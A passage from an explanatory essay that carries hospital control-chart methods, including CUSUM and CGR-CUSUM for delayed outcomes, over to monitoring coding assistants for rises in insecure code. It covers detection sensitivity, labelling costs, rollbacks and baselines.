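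English hospitals have since begun to use more control charts, and a trial of staff training shows again why a control group matters. *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of control charts in board papers rose by 30 percentage points at seven hospitals that received the training, and by 29 points at eight that were still waiting for it. Almost all the trainees who gave feedback said they had learned something. The trial had too few hospitals to rule out some effect from the training, but most of the increase clearly had other causes.

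### From hospitals to coding assistants

A large provider has far more data than any hospital. An average chart received 46 admissions a month, while a provider with a million outputs a day produces that many outputs in about four seconds. With a perfect scanner and an exactly known baseline, it could detect a rise in insecure code from 2% to 2.1% in about five hours, with one false alarm every 25 days. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise making charts less sensitive if they pick up changes too small to matter. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point may well be too small to matter in a factory, but for this provider it would mean 1,000 more insecure outputs a day.

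A provider can also find out whether an alarm was real, which the hospitals never managed. It needs people to label fresh outputs from the suspect version and the previous one, because the outputs that set off the alarm contain unusually many flagged ones whether or not anything has changed. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in insecure outputs from 2% to 4%, they would need to label about 1,100 from each version. At ten minutes per output, this would take one person about ten weeks.

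Repeatable tests detect a rise much faster, but hospitals can't use them because they can't treat the same patients again with earlier staff. In the earlier example, where the probes' rate of insecure code rises from 30% to 46%, about 140 outputs from each version are enough, and prepared attacks can automatically test whether each output is insecure.

If the suspected change is a new release, the provider can usually restore the previous version quickly. But rolling everyone back at once raises the problem of the 61% again, because the observed rate would probably fall even after a false alarm. If the suspected harm is mild, the provider could first roll back a random half of users and compare the two groups. If it is serious, the provider should protect all users immediately and look for the cause with offline tests.

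A baseline is much harder to establish for an assistant than for a hospital. The English system bases its expected death rates on ten years of national data and updates them every year, because hospital deaths have been falling. One trust provides less than 1% of that data on average, so its baseline hardly moves even if its care gets worse. If an operator compares an assistant only with its own recent past, the baseline can get worse along with the assistant. Comparing several assistants on the same tasks would be closer to the hospital system, and might reveal one that has been writing insecure code for a long time. But there are only a few widely used assistants, and each may have many releases in a month.

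Hospital records are also rarely wrong about whether a patient died, though they may be wrong about the patient's illness and therefore about the expected risk. A scanner can be wrong about whether code is insecure, and its errors can change with each new version of the assistant.

Where the true outcome takes a long time to appear, medicine offers a useful method. A hip implant can fail years after the operation, just as developers may discover a flaw months after an assistant wrote the code. Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, describe charts that use such data without waiting for a fixed follow-up period. For a suspected doubling of the failure rate, the evidence is

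$$0.693 \times N - \Lambda$$

where $N$ is the number of failures so far and $\Lambda$ is the number that one would normally expect by now, given how long each implant has been in place. Each failure raises the evidence, and each day without one lowers it slightly. As in an ordinary CUSUM, the chart uses the starting point with the most evidence.

In the earlier example of late labels, 4% of outputs were insecure, and people discovered a quarter of the flaws within one month and half within three. Among 1,000 one-month-old outputs and 1,000 three-month-old outputs, they would normally have found 10 + 20 = 30 flaws by now. If they have found 50, the evidence for a doubling of the insecure rate is 0.693 × 50 − 30, or about 4.7. The operator can calculate this without waiting for all the outputs to reach the same age, but needs to know how quickly people normally find flaws.

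Gomon and colleagues' own version of the chart also estimates the size of the rise from the data. In their analysis, an older chart that relies on users to guess the size detects problems more slowly when they guess wrong. The new chart can still be slower than an older one whose users guessed correctly, because its estimate takes time to stabilize.

A regulator can also respond to the English alerts by asking a trust for an explanation and keeping the case open until the trust provides an acceptable plan. An outside tracker of coding assistants, such as Marginlab's, can publish an alarm but can't make the provider investigate.
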